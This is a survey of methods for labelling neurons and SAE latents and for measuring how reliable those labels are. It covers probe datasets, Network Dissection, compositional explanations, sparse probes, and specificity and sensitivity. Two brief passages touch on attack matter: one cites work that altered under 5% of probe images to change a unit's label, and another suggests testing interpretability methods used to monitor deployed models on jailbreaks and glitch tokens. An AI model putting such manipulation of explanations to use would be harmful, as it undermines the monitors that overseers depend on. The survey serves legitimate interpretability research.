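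Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a probe dataset that resembles the network's training data, and suggest a way to measure the resemblance. They discarded the network's final layer and trained a new one on the probe images to reproduce the network's original predictions. The new layer matched 75.7% of the predictions on ADE20k and 63.7% on Pascal, so ADE20k is somewhat closer to the training data, but neither is very close. Researchers using Network Dissection have few alternatives, because few large datasets have labelled concepts. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested only one scene classifier this way, so the proportion of labels that change with the dataset could differ for other networks.

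Whoever supplies the probe dataset can choose the label a unit receives. *Corrupting Neuron Explanations of Deep Visual Features* (2023) describes changing a unit's label from "bus" to "bed" by altering less than 5% of the images.

### How much data a label needs

Some disagreement between datasets is just sampling error, which more data will reduce. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, work out how much. They treat the probe dataset as a random sample from some larger population of inputs. For several common scores, with probability at least 1 − δ, the measured value differs from the true one by no more than:

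√( ln(2/δ) / 2n )

For specificity, n is the number of inputs that activate the unit, and for sensitivity, n is the number of inputs that contain the concept, which can be far smaller than the dataset.

For example, if a concept appears in one image in 1,000, a probe dataset of 10,000 images will contain about ten examples of it. With δ at 0.05, the measured sensitivity could be wrong by as much as 0.43. Reducing the maximum error to 0.05 takes about 740 examples, or about 740,000 images. If a researcher is choosing the best of 1,000 labels, δ has to be divided by 1,000 to cover all of them, which raises the requirement to about 2.1 million images. These are worst-case guarantees, and the actual error will usually be smaller.

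Yan and colleagues also propose checking whether a label is stable by repeatedly resampling the probe dataset and finding the best label each time, which produces a set of plausible labels instead of one.

Both results apply only to the population the probe dataset came from. Testing a million more Quora questions would better estimate how often neuron 221 responds to song questions on Quora, and resampling those questions would probably keep producing the same label, but neither would show that the label fails on Wikipedia.

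### Very large corpora

Researchers now use much larger and more varied text. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) studies neurons that promote one particular next word, using the Pile, a collection of many smaller datasets. The prompts that activated each neuron most strongly came from at least two of those datasets, which makes a consistent theme more convincing. The paper acknowledges that a neuron could still activate most strongly in only one kind of text. By November 2026, Tigges and colleagues were comparing neurons' behaviour with a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

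Four days after they published, testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, argued on LessWrong that the distribution of prompts is still crucial. One of the main reasons for interpretability research is to explain and anticipate surprising behaviour, including behaviour on inputs unlike the training data. On this view, a description that predicts a neuron on familiar text has passed the less important test. The post asks which texts Goodfire used, and suggests five kinds on which to test interpretability methods:

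- patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself, such as a series of observations from a randomly generated process;
- random words strung together;
- "glitch" tokens and sequences that make models behave strangely;
- system prompts and other documents that developers emphasize in later stages of training;
- jailbreaks and malicious prompts.

The post reports no experiments, so it gives reasons to doubt that the results generalize but no evidence that they don't. Even if Cammarata is right that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job on ordinary text, the figure could be much lower on jailbreaks, or about the same.

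The objection applies to SAE latents as well as neurons. If anything, it seems stronger for latents, because a corpus determines both which latents the autoencoder learns and which examples people see when they label them.

A very large corpus does help reveal a unit's rare secondary uses, such as the tornado mode that Tigges and colleagues found in a neuron for Colorado. If one token in a million comes from a certain kind of text, a 20-million-token corpus contains about 20 such tokens, and a 10-billion-token corpus about 10,000.

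A larger dataset doesn't help if the researcher still reads only the top-ranked examples. In the BERT study, the activation ranges of the top-ten lists from two corpora overlapped in only 38% of comparisons. In the other 62%, all ten examples from one corpus activated the unit more strongly than all ten from the other. Pooling the two corpora in those cases would give a top ten drawn entirely from one of them, with a clear theme and no sign of the disagreement between them.

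The proportion of each kind of text in the dataset also affects how specific a unit appears. Suppose a unit fires on 50% of legal sentences and 1% of all others. If half the corpus is legal text, 98% of the unit's firings are on legal sentences, so the label "legal text" has high specificity. If legal text is 1% of the corpus, the specificity falls to 34%. The unit and its 50% sensitivity are the same in both cases.

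Finally, even 10 billion tokens can miss a neuron's strongest inputs, as the text that Tigges and colleagues wrote for their neurons showed.

### Checking a label across datasets

These results suggest a procedure for anyone who wants to label a unit and rely on the label:

1. **Collect examples from several corpora, and keep them separate.** One corpus should resemble the model's training data and another the text on which people will use the label. Add at least two of other kinds. For each corpus, list the strongest examples at each pole and a random sample of weaker ones.

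2. **Include controls.** Mix in sets of random inputs and top examples for random directions, and don't tell the judges which are which. Hide the corpus too, if its style doesn't give it away. Use at least two judges per set, since one judge will often see a pattern in random text.

3. **Write the label from some corpora and test it on the others.** Calculate specificity and sensitivity for each corpus separately, and count the examples behind each figure. If a held-out corpus contains only ten occurrences of the concept, the result says very little.

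4. **Write inputs that could break the label.** Suppose the label for neuron 221 is "questions about the meaning of a song". Several of BERT's neurons responded most strongly to Quora questions with nested quotation marks, so punctuation is an obvious rival explanation. Write song questions without quotation marks, and the same questions with film titles in place of songs. If the first kind fails to activate the neuron, punctuation may matter more than music. If film titles work equally well, the label is too narrow.

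5. **Try unusual inputs.** The five kinds that testingthewaters lists are a reasonable start, especially for a label that someone intends to use in monitoring a deployed model.

6. **State where the label holds.** If it fails on a held-out corpus, look for a broader description that covers both, and test that on a corpus that played no part in writing it. If there isn't one, report the label together with its corpus. "Song questions, on Quora" may be a perfectly good description of neuron 221 for someone who only wants to study Quora questions.

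## Matching units to labelled concepts with Network Dissection

Ramaswamy and colleagues got their labels from Network Dissection, which uses a formula to label each unit, so nobody has to look at the unit's examples. In *Network Dissection* (2017), Bau, Zhou and colleagues treat each channel of an image network as a detector for one concept, and score it against images in which people have marked where buses, legs, wood and other concepts appear.

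### The labelled images

The marked images come from Broden (the Broadly and Densely Labeled Dataset), which merges five existing collections into about 60,000 images with 1,197 concepts. The concepts belong to six categories:

| Category | Concepts | Average number of images per concept |
|---|---|---|
| Object | 584 | 491 |
| Scene | 468 | 38 |
| Part | 234 | 854 |
| Texture | 47 | 140 |
| Material | 32 | 1,703 |
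| Colour | 11 | 59,250 |

The categories add up to 1,376, probably because some words belong to more than one. Scene and texture labels cover whole images, and the others apply to individual pixels. A pixel can have several labels, so one on a black cat's leg is labelled "cat", "leg" and "black". Bau and colleagues merged synonyms, ignored distinctions such as left and right, and dropped any concept with fewer than ten images.

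### From activations to a label

The procedure for one unit has six steps:

1. Run the network on every Broden image and record the unit's grid of activations.
2. Find the threshold T that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in all images. On a 14 × 14 grid, that is about one position per image on average.
3. Enlarge each grid to the size of the labelled image, using bilinear interpolation, which fills in the pixels between grid points with weighted averages of the nearest values.
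4. Mark every pixel where the enlarged activation is at least T. Call the marked region M(x) for image x.
5. For each concept c, whose labelled region is L(x), add up the overlaps and the combined areas over the dataset, then divide:

   IoU = Σ |M(x) ∩ L(x)| / Σ |M(x) ∪ L(x)|

6. Give the unit the concept with the highest IoU, and count the unit as a *detector* for it if the IoU is above 0.04.

The sums in step 5 include only images with at least one label from the concept's category. A photograph from the texture collection has no object labels, so it can't be used to measure how well a unit detects buses.

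Suppose a unit is active on 1,000 pixels in the whole dataset, people labelled 1,600 pixels "bus", and 200 pixels are in both groups. The combined area is 1,000 + 1,600 − 200 = 2,400 pixels, so the IoU is 200/2,400 = 0.083. That is about twice the cut-off, so the unit counts as a bus detector if no other concept scores higher. Yet only 20% of its active pixels are on buses, and it is active on only 12.5% of the bus pixels.

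Bau and colleagues score a layer by its number of *unique detectors*, which is the number of different concepts its units detect, so ten units that detect sky add only one to the score.

### Findings by layer, architecture and training task

In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, the longer journal version, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) compare the method's labels with human descriptions for all five convolutional layers of an AlexNet trained to recognize scenes. People had written a short phrase for each unit after seeing its top image patches, and other raters had checked whether the phrase was valid. New raters then saw 15 images with the unit's most active regions highlighted and judged whether a phrase described most of the regions, without knowing whether a person or Network Dissection had produced it.

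| Layer | Units | Units with a valid human description | ...of a colour or texture | ...of an object, part or scene | Raters accept the human phrase | Raters accept the Network Dissection label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 57 | 55 | 2 | 82% | 37% |
| 2 | 256 | 126 | 98 | 26 | 76% | 56% |
| 3 | 384 | 247 | 108 | 137 | 83% | 54% |
| 4 | 384 | 258 | 91 | 158 | 82% | 59% |
| 5 | 256 | 194 | 35 | 151 | 91% | 71% |

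Units in early layers mostly respond to colours and textures, while those in later layers mostly respond to objects. The automatic labels are worse than the human ones at every layer, and they are weakest where Broden's vocabulary fits badly. In the fifth layer, raters accepted 75% of the labels for object units and 39% of those for texture units. Like other methods based on top examples, this one tests only strong activations.

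The last convolutional layer of ResNet had the most unique detectors, followed by those of DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. This order depends partly on layer size, and VGG had the most unique detectors as a share of the layer's units. Tripling AlexNet's last convolutional layer from 256 to 768 units let it detect many more concepts at almost the same accuracy, but going to 1,024 or 2,048 units added few new ones.

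The scores of individual units are low even in the best networks. Bau and colleagues give the best-matching unit for five concepts in three networks trained on scenes:

| Concept | ResNet-152 | GoogLeNet | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| House | 0.142 | 0.137 | 0.070 |
| Dog | 0.216 | 0.203 | 0.205 |
| Train | 0.293 | 0.145 | 0.126 |
| Plant | 0.126 | 0.139 | 0.086 |
| Airplane | 0.172 | 0.164 | 0.150 |

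The training task also affects how many detectors a network has and of what kind. Networks trained to recognize scenes had more detectors than networks trained to recognize objects, perhaps because a scene contains many objects and recognizing them helps to identify the scene. Zhou and colleagues also examined 12 self-supervised networks, which learn from unlabelled images by solving artificial tasks such as putting shuffled pieces back in order. These had many texture detectors and few object detectors. The network that learned to colour in grey photographs had almost no colour detectors, as one would expect, since its inputs had no colour.

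A network can be accurate without having many detectors. Batch normalization, which rescales activations during training, greatly reduced the number of detectors in AlexNet while accuracy rose from 50.0% to 50.5%. Randomly rotating a layer's activations also removed most of its detectors without changing what the network could do.

A unit's label can change when the network learns a new task. Zhou and colleagues retrained an object classifier on scenes, and 139 of the 256 units in its last convolutional layer kept their concepts. The other 117 changed, including one that went from white dogs to waterfalls. The old and new concepts had similar shapes in 47 of these units, similar textures in 31 and similar colours in 18, while only 8 units had no clear link between the two. Some of these units may respond mainly to a shape or texture that is only indirectly reflected in the label.

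### Where the score misleads

A unit that responds to the corners of rooms, one of Zhou and colleagues' examples, would score badly because Broden has no label for them. A unit for the legs of wooden stools would also score badly, because it would match only a small part of the region labelled "chair". Network Dissection sometimes gives a unit the closest available label instead. For example, people described one AlexNet unit as responding to horizontal lines, but Network Dissection labelled it "crosswalk".

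The size of a concept also limits its IoU. A unit marks about 0.5% of pixels. If a concept covers 20% of pixels, the IoU can't exceed 0.005/0.2 = 0.025, even if every marked pixel falls on the concept. The IoU can exceed 0.04 only if the concept covers between about 0.02% and 12.5% of pixels. (These limits shift somewhat for categories whose sums leave out some images.) Two units with the same IoU, one for sky and one for lamps, may therefore differ greatly in quality.

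This is part of why the 0.5% threshold matters. When Zhou and colleagues raised it towards 4%, units that had matched specific objects began to match colours, textures and large regions. For instance, a unit for paintings and a unit for horses both got the label "brown". They chose a strict threshold to bring out a unit's most specific preferences, which is reasonable, but the label therefore describes only the top 0.5% of the unit's activations. Changing the 0.04 cut-off has less effect on comparisons, because it changes how many units count as detectors in every network but leaves the order of the networks the same.

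The word "detector" is the most questionable part of the method. If a unit and a concept cover equally many pixels, only 7.7% of each one's pixels need to overlap for an IoU of 0.04. In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) took the units with the highest Network Dissection score for "bus" in three networks and ranked ImageNet photographs by activation. Researchers in an earlier study had called a unit an object detector if at least 75% of its 60 strongest images shared a theme. None of the three bus units reached that level, and at least one had no buses among its top 60.

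Gale and colleagues suggest that one might reasonably call a unit a detector if, at some threshold, it has more hits than misses and more hits than false alarms. Applied to pixels, this standard requires an IoU above one third, since IoU is hits divided by the sum of hits, misses and false alarms. Even the train unit in ResNet-152, at 0.293, falls short. This is a harsh test for a coarse grid, though, because a unit that always fired in the right place would still get the outlines wrong.

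A unit with a low IoU can still carry a lot of information. The follow-up paper *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) describes an airplane unit in VGG-16 with an IoU of 0.09. The network was trained only to classify scenes, such as "airfield" and "hangar", but a threshold on this unit separated airplanes from everything else on ImageNet with 85.6% balanced accuracy.

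That doesn't make it a good airplane detector. If its error rate is the same on images with and without airplanes, it is above the threshold on 14.4% of images without one. Only 2 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are airplanes, so about 1% of the images above the threshold would show one.

The same paper raised the activation threshold to 1% and replaced the human labels with the output of a segmentation model, a network that assigns concepts to pixels. The new labels made it possible to match units against 1,825 concepts. The 512 units in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16 matched 51 kinds of object, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 2017 ones because both the threshold and the labels changed.

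### Several units for one concept

Network Dissection starts with a unit and looks for its best concept. Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, start with a concept and ask how many units it takes to find it. For each concept they learn a weight w for every unit in a layer, and predict whether the concept is present at each position:

M = σ( w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + … ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here m is 1 if the unit is above its 0.5% threshold at that position and 0 otherwise. The concept counts as present if M is above ½, which happens when the weighted sum is positive. Suppose the weights for "dog" are 2 for a torso unit, 1 for a snout unit and −3 for a wheel unit. A position where only the torso and snout units are active has a sum of 3 and counts as dog, while one where only the torso and wheel units are active has a sum of −1 and does not.

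Fong and Vedaldi learned the weights for combining units on one set of Broden images and measured IoU on another. The combination did at least as well as the best single unit for 91.6% of concepts in the first layer of AlexNet and 75.7% in the fifth. It did worse mostly on concepts with too few training images or objects covering less than 1% of an image. In the fifth layer, performance peaked with about 8 units for parts and materials, 16 for objects and 128 for colours.

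They also found that a unit could be the best match for several concepts. One fifth-layer unit responded to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows, a single theme that Broden divides by species. About 15% of first-layer units were the best match for at least 20 concepts, but that layer has only 64 units for 682 concepts, so the average unit is the best match for 10.7.

These results show that a single unit rarely captures all of a layer's information about a concept. They don't show that units are polysemantic, because a concept such as "dog" could be spread over torso, snout and tail units that each have one clear meaning. The weights also come from a new classifier trained on top of the network, so they show what information the layer contains, but the network itself may not combine it in the same way.

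### Several concepts for one unit

Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, allow a unit's label to be a logical formula, such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". They score a formula as before, by the IoU between the pixels that satisfy it and the unit's active region. There are too many formulas to test them all, so they use beam search. They take the ten best single concepts, join each to every other concept with AND, OR or AND NOT, keep the ten best results, and repeat until the formula reaches a maximum length.

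They tried this on the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained on scenes. The mean IoU was 0.059 with one concept per unit, as in ordinary Network Dissection, and 0.099 with up to ten. One unit was labelled "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. A formula of ten concepts, including volleyball courts, baseball fields and tennis courts but excluding football fields, raised its IoU to 0.17. The unit turned out to respond to sports grounds in general.

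This kind of improvement is hard to avoid, because shorter formulas remain available as the maximum length grows. A low score is also easy to improve. Adding a second, non-overlapping concept with OR raises the IoU whenever that concept's ratio of active to inactive pixels is higher than the current IoU. For example, the bus unit has an IoU of 200/2,400, or 0.083. Adding "fire escape", which covers 300 pixels, 40 of them active, raises the IoU to 240/2,660, or 0.090, although the unit is inactive on 87% of the fire escape pixels.

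A better formula doesn't settle whether a unit is monosemantic either, because a person still has to decide whether the concepts it lists belong together. Mu and Andreas inspected 128 units and judged that 69% had learned a meaningful combination and 31% were polysemantic. Of the 88 meaningful units, 50 had formulas whose words were clearly related, and 10 responded to a narrower version of a labelled concept. The other 28 had formulas whose words seemed unrelated, such as "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", but the images shared a visual feature that Broden does not label, in this case vertical rails. Judged by the words alone, those 28 units would also look polysemantic, which would raise the polysemantic share from 31% to 53%.

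The search adds some uncertainty. In *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, La Rosa and Gilpin (2025) present an algorithm that always finds the best formula of up to three concepts. Beam search had missed it for 9% of units in a ResNet, 23% in AlexNet and 39% in DenseNet. The optimal formulas scored only slightly higher, with the average for the affected ResNet units rising from 0.073 to 0.077, but some had different meanings. For one unit, beam search gave "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room", while the optimal algorithm gave "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit". Both have the same IoU because no image shows a ball pit in a dining room. The data therefore can't show whether the unit would respond to one, though the first formula implies it wouldn't.

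### Labels from an open vocabulary

Labelling pixels takes a lot of work, so several methods instead use a model that connects images and text. Oikarinen and Weng's CLIP-Dissect uses OpenAI's CLIP, which scores how well an image matches a piece of text. The user can choose any set of images and any list of words. For each word, CLIP-Dissect compares the unit's activations on the images with CLIP's scores for the same images and that word, then labels the unit with the word whose scores follow the most similar pattern. The method needs no manual labelling and works for units without a spatial grid. But it compares whole images, so it may struggle to distinguish a unit for boats from a unit for water if the two usually appear together.

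MILAN, which Hernandez and colleagues introduced in 2022, produces a phrase instead of choosing a word. It takes the image regions E that activate the unit most and looks for the description d with the highest value of

log p(d | E) − λ log p(d)

The first term is high if the description fits the regions. The second term penalizes descriptions that would fit almost anything, such as "objects", and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The probabilities come from a model trained on descriptions that people wrote for units. Because MILAN starts from the most active regions, it shares the main weakness of top-activating examples.

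La Rosa and Gilpin's *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) keeps the IoU and the logical formulas, but a segmentation model labels the images instead of humans, using any list of words the user supplies. If a label is too coarse, the user can add words and rerun the search. The paper divides each unit's activations into five bands, following *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023). For 512 units of a scene classifier, the average IoU in the strongest band was 0.079 with the model's labels and 0.070 with human labels. In the weakest band, it was 0.212 with the model's labels and 0.219 with human labels.

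Automatic labels thus seem to work about as well as human ones on this measure. A higher IoU might mean that the model's labels are better, but it might also mean that two neural networks make similar mistakes. The labels also still depend on the list of words, because the segmentation model gives each pixel the most likely word on the list. If the right word is missing, the pixel may get a wrong one.

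### Labelled concepts in text

Broden-style labels don't carry over easily to language models, and *CoSy* (2024), a method for evaluating descriptions of units, notes that Network Dissection and compositional explanations mainly suit convolutional units. But the same idea works if tokens or sentences replace pixels. Mu and Andreas applied their formulas to a network that judges whether one sentence contradicts or follows from another, using words and parts of speech as concepts. Some neurons were crude shortcuts. One fired when the second sentence contained words such as "sitting", "eating" or "sleeping", and pushed the network towards answering "contradiction". The higher a neuron's IoU, the less accurate the network tended to be when that neuron was active (a correlation of −0.60), whereas the correlation was positive in the scene classifier (+0.31). A neuron that closely matches a simple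 concept may therefore be a sign of a problem in the network.

Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, test labelled concepts on a larger scale, using more than 100 concepts and seven Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The concepts include the language of a document, the programming language of a file, parts of speech, and facts about people. For each one, they train a *sparse probe*, a classifier that predicts from a layer's activations whether the concept is present, but may use at most k neurons:

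score = b + w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₖaₖ

A probe that uses k neurons starts with those whose average activation differs most between examples with and without the concept. For small k, an exact search then finds the best set. For larger k, a classifier is trained, the neurons with the smallest weights are dropped, and the process repeats. With k = 1, the probe finds the single neuron that best matches the concept.

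They measure success on new data with the F1 score. It combines sensitivity with precision, the share of activations that fit the label (interpretability researchers sometimes call this specificity, a word that statisticians use for something else):

F1 = 2 × precision × sensitivity / (precision + sensitivity)

F1 and IoU are calculated from the same counts of hits, misses and false alarms, and IoU = F1 / (2 − F1). Network Dissection's IoU cut-off of 0.04 corresponds to an F1 of only 0.077. One neuron that Gurnee and colleagues found for the titles of scientific papers had an F1 above 0.95, which corresponds to an IoU above 0.90.

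However, such figures depend on which examples without the concept are used for comparison. The researchers had compared titles with other tokens from the papers. They found that titles made up less than half of all the neuron's activations, and section headings made up the rest. Headings are so rare among ordinary tokens that they hardly affected the score. "Titles and headings" would be a better label, but the probe couldn't produce it because nobody had labelled headings.

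The problem was worse for compound words. Gurnee and colleagues looked for neurons that fire on phrases such as "social security" but not on either word in other combinations. They found many that made the distinction almost perfectly, but in a wider range of text these neurons also fired on a huge variety of unrelated phrases. A researcher who tested only the chosen phrases would have called each neuron monosemantic. Adding up the activations of three such neurons separated "social security" from almost everything else, because each neuron fired on different unrelated phrases.

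Their most convincing single-concept neurons responded to whole contexts. One fired on the word "return" in Go code but not in code in other programming languages, and another fired on French text. To check the French neuron, they recorded its activation on every token, which ruled out that it fired only on, say, French nouns. It also fired on French names in text in other languages. They consider neurons like these monosemantic but say this is extremely difficult to prove, since someone would have to define French and then search billions of tokens for rare exceptions.

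Precision and sensitivity can show how a label is wrong. A neuron with high sensitivity and low precision may be polysemantic or represent something broader than the label. For example, one neuron fired on every passive verb, but also on neighbouring prepositions. High precision with low sensitivity suggests that the neuron represents something narrower than the label, as when it fires on most verbs but not on passive ones or a few other kinds.

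When one neuron detects a concept poorly but several together detect it well, the network may have a separate neuron for each kind of case, as Gurnee and colleagues point out, rather than spreading the concept over polysemantic neurons. For example, a network could represent athletes with one neuron for each type of athlete. The researchers found neurons that fire on the names of particular types of athlete, but average activations on each token showed that most of these neurons responded to anything related to the sport, including players' names. The neuron for hockey players was an exception and seemed to respond to Canada.

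## Specificity and sensitivity across a unit's activation range

Gurnee and colleagues could tell how a label was wrong by comparing precision with sensitivity. Both depend on how strong an activation must be to count. A high threshold keeps only the strongest activations, which usually fit the label best, but leaves out weaker activations on the same concept.

If a unit counts as active when its activation a is above a threshold t, specificity (the interpretability researchers' word for precision) and sensitivity are:

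specificity = (tokens with the concept where a > t) / (all tokens where a > t)

sensitivity = (tokens with the concept where a > t) / (all tokens with the concept)

Suppose a concept is present on 1,000 of 1,000,000 tokens. A unit is active on 2,000 tokens, and 600 of those carry the concept. Its specificity is 600/2,000 = 30%, and its sensitivity is 600/1,000 = 60%. Now suppose the unit's 100 strongest activations are all on the concept, as are 300 of the next 400. The figures change with the threshold:

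| Activations that count | With the concept | Specificity | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest 100 | 100 | 100% | 10% |
| Strongest 500 | 400 | 80% | 40% |
| All 2,000 | 600 | 30% | 60% |

Some studies instead report specificity for separate bands of activation, which makes the decline look steeper. In this example, specificity is 100% for the strongest 100 activations, 75% for the next 400 and 13% for the weakest 1,500.

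In medicine and statistics, specificity is the share of cases *without* the condition that test negative. By this definition, the unit's specificity is 99.9%, because it is inactive on 997,600 of the 999,000 tokens that lack the concept. But a unit that fired on 2,000 tokens at random would have a specificity of 99.8%, so this measure is almost useless for rare concepts. The unit's precision is 30%, which is 300 times the 0.1% expected from random firing.

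### Specificity at each activation level

To see how specificity varies with activation strength, someone has to know which of millions of tokens carry the concept. Bricken and colleagues chose concepts that a computer can recognise from the characters alone, such as Arabic script, Hebrew and DNA sequences. For each one they built a *computational proxy*, which scores a string s by

log( P(s | concept) / P(s) )

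P(s) is the probability of the string in the dataset as a whole, and P(s | concept) is its probability within the concept. A positive score means the string is more typical of the concept than of text in general. The DNA score treats a sequence as a random string of the letters A, T, C and G, so any eight-letter sequence has a probability of 1 in 4⁸, or about 1 in 65,000. The same eight capitals are much less likely in ordinary text.

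Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the model's training tokens, but 81% of the tokens on which one SAE latent is active. The share is 25% at the latent's weakest activations and 98% at activations above 5. Even 25% is about 190 times the base rate, so the weak activations aren't random, though three quarters of them are on non-Arabic tokens.

Some of the decline can come from errors in the proxy. The DNA proxy misses sequences that contain spaces, punctuation or missing letters, so it counts some of the DNA latent's correct activations as mistakes. Above an activation of 6, all ten randomly chosen examples were DNA.

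Bricken and colleagues also examined sensitivity but cared more about specificity, because polysemantic units typically fire on clearly unrelated things. The Arabic latent failed to activate on five instances of the prefix "al-" (the Arabic "the"), and another latent for Arabic script activated on exactly those five. When a character took up two tokens, the latent activated only on the second, and a different latent activated on the first. A latent can therefore have low sensitivity even if several latents together cover the concept well.

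Another approach is to weight each activation by its strength. In the worked example, suppose the strongest 100 activations average 10, the next 400 average 4 and the remaining 1,500 average 0.5. The activations then total 3,350, of which about 2,300 comes from activations on the concept, so the weighted specificity is 69% instead of 30%. This weighting is reasonable if an activation's effect on the model is proportional to its strength, which is approximately true in the one-layer transformer that Bricken and colleagues studied. They acknowledge that there is no conclusive argument for larger models.

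### A language model as the judge

Few concepts have a convenient alphabet. For more abstract ones, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, had a language model do the scoring. They trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. Another Anthropic model, Claude 3 Opus, then read roughly 1,000 activating passages for each of four latents and scored each passage against the latent's label:

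- **0:** the label has nothing to do with the passage.
- **1:** the label is related to the passage, but only vaguely or not near the marked text.
- **2:** the label is loosely related to the marked text, or related to the text near it.
- **3:** the label cleanly fits the marked text.

The four latents were labeled Golden Gate Bridge, brain sciences, tourist attractions and transit infrastructure. Their strong activations fitted these labels consistently, but their weak ones fitted less well. For example, the bridge latent activated weakly on other San Francisco landmarks, and the transit latent activated weakly on instructions about which holes to put mechanical parts through.

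There are several possible reasons why weak activations fit worse:

- The model may use activation strength to express how confident it is that the concept is present.
- The latent may respond strongly to central examples of its concept and weakly to related ones.
- The autoencoder may have separated the concepts imperfectly.
- Other latents may interfere, since their directions overlap slightly.
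- The label may be a little wrong, and the error may show up only where the activation is weak.

If the last explanation is correct, a better label would fix the problem. If the second is correct, the weakly activating inputs that seem wrong are part of the concept, like the MAGA hats that weakly activate Cammarata's Donald Trump neuron. If the weak activations come from interference between latents, they are closer to noise, and it makes sense to remove them. Templeton and colleagues report that setting activations below a threshold to zero can improve specificity without adding much error to the autoencoder's reconstruction.

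They chose those four latents because they were easy to label. To compare SAE latents with neurons more fairly, they applied the same rubric to a random selection of each, and the latents were significantly more specific than neurons in the preceding layer. But the rubric scores a unit together with its label, so a neuron can score badly because its label is poor. The comparison also predates the 2026 work on neuron poles. A neuron with one meaning at each end of its activation range could look much more specific if each end had its own label.

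### Why sensitivity is harder to measure

Measuring specificity requires only a list of a unit's activations. Measuring sensitivity requires finding text that contains the concept without using the unit to find it. Templeton and colleagues said they had no rigorous way to do this at scale, because it is difficult to generate text about a concept without bias. A latent may also represent something narrower than its label. If a latent labelled "bridges" responds only to suspension bridges, it will miss most text about bridges even if it detects suspension bridges perfectly.

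In one basic check, the Golden Gate Bridge latent activated strongly on the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages, and it had the highest average activation of any latent on each version. This is encouraging, but a sentence that introduces the bridge by name is an easy test.

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, avoid labels altogether. For each latent, they:

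1. run the model on 2 million tokens and collect 15 passages that activate the latent, ten of them the strongest and five sampled in a way that favours strong activations;
2. cut each passage down to the activating token and ten tokens on each side;
3. show the passages to GPT-4.1-mini, a language model, which writes ten new ones like them;
4. count the share of new passages that activate the latent.

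Omitting the label prevents a bad label from making a good latent look insensitive. In early trials, adding an automatically written description made the new passages less likely to activate the latent, apparently because some descriptions were too general.

They applied the test to 10,000 latents from an SAE with 1 million latents, trained on the language model Gemma 2 2B. Only 2,061 qualified, because a latent had to have at least 15 activating passages and still activate on 90% of them after they were shortened. Of those, 1,347 scored at least 0.9 on an automated test of interpretability. Most of these interpretable latents passed, but 82 (6%) activated on half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 (2%) activated on a fifth or fewer. The proportion that fail could be higher among the latents that didn't qualify, which activate more rarely or depend on more context.

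To check that the generated passages resembled the real ones, human judges rated 102 examples without knowing where each came from. They found 79% of the generated passages that failed to activate a latent to be indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of those that activated it. They rated only one of the 62 failures as unrelated. So the low sensitivity scores don't come from bad writing by GPT-4.1-mini. But the judges might have overlooked some narrow property that the real examples share, so this test can't always distinguish a latent that misses part of its concept from one whose concept is narrower than people realise.

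Larger SAEs had lower average sensitivity, at 0.85 to 0.87 with 1 million latents compared with 0.92 to 0.94 with 65,000. Tian and colleagues found the same trend in seven types of smaller SAE. One possible cause is *feature absorption*, in which a latent for mathematics, for example, stops activating on algebra because a more specialised latent activates instead. A larger dictionary can hold more of these specialised latents. However, the requirements excluded 51% of latents in the 65,000-latent SAEs and 79% in the 1-million-latent SAEs, so the two averages cover differently selected groups.

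### Whether a paraphrase still activates the latent

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, define sensitivity as the probability that a latent active on one text is also active on a paraphrase of it. This is closer to reliability than to coverage, since a latent that activates on only one in ten texts about dogs could score perfectly if it also activates on every paraphrase of those texts.

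They studied TopK SAEs, which give each latent a score and keep only the k highest, setting the others to zero. (Latents among the top k also become zero if their score is negative.) On the small language model GPT-2, they tried three dictionary sizes with three values of k, and trained three SAEs for each combination. The table averages over dictionary sizes:

| Latents kept (k) | Sensitivity of rare latents | Inputs with a near-tie at the cutoff |
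|---|---|---|
| 32 | 64.5% | 10% |
| 64 | 59.1% | 27% |
| 128 | 49.7% | 54% |

Increasing k made the autoencoder's reconstructions more accurate but the rare latents less reliable. Dictionary size changed their average sensitivity by only 1.9 points.

Suppose k is 3, so only the three highest-scoring latents are active, and the four highest scores on a text are 5.0, 3.1, 2.02 and 2.00. A paraphrase might change the last two scores to 1.99 and 2.01, which would make the third latent inactive although its score had barely changed. In one real case with k at 128, a latent ranked 128th on the original text, 0.022 above the cutoff, and fell to 155th on the paraphrase. Across the experiment, 94.1% of the active latents closest to the cutoff dropped out after paraphrasing, compared with 0.6% of those farthest from it.

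Huang and colleagues then added a training penalty that pushes the latents active on a text to score higher than their nearest competitors on its paraphrase. On 1,712 text pairs not used to choose the method, the sensitivity of rare latents rose from 46.7% to 55.5%, with almost no loss of reconstruction accuracy. Sensitivity rose only 1.7 points on Qwen2.5-1.5B, where it was already 93%, and fell slightly on Gemma-2-9B.

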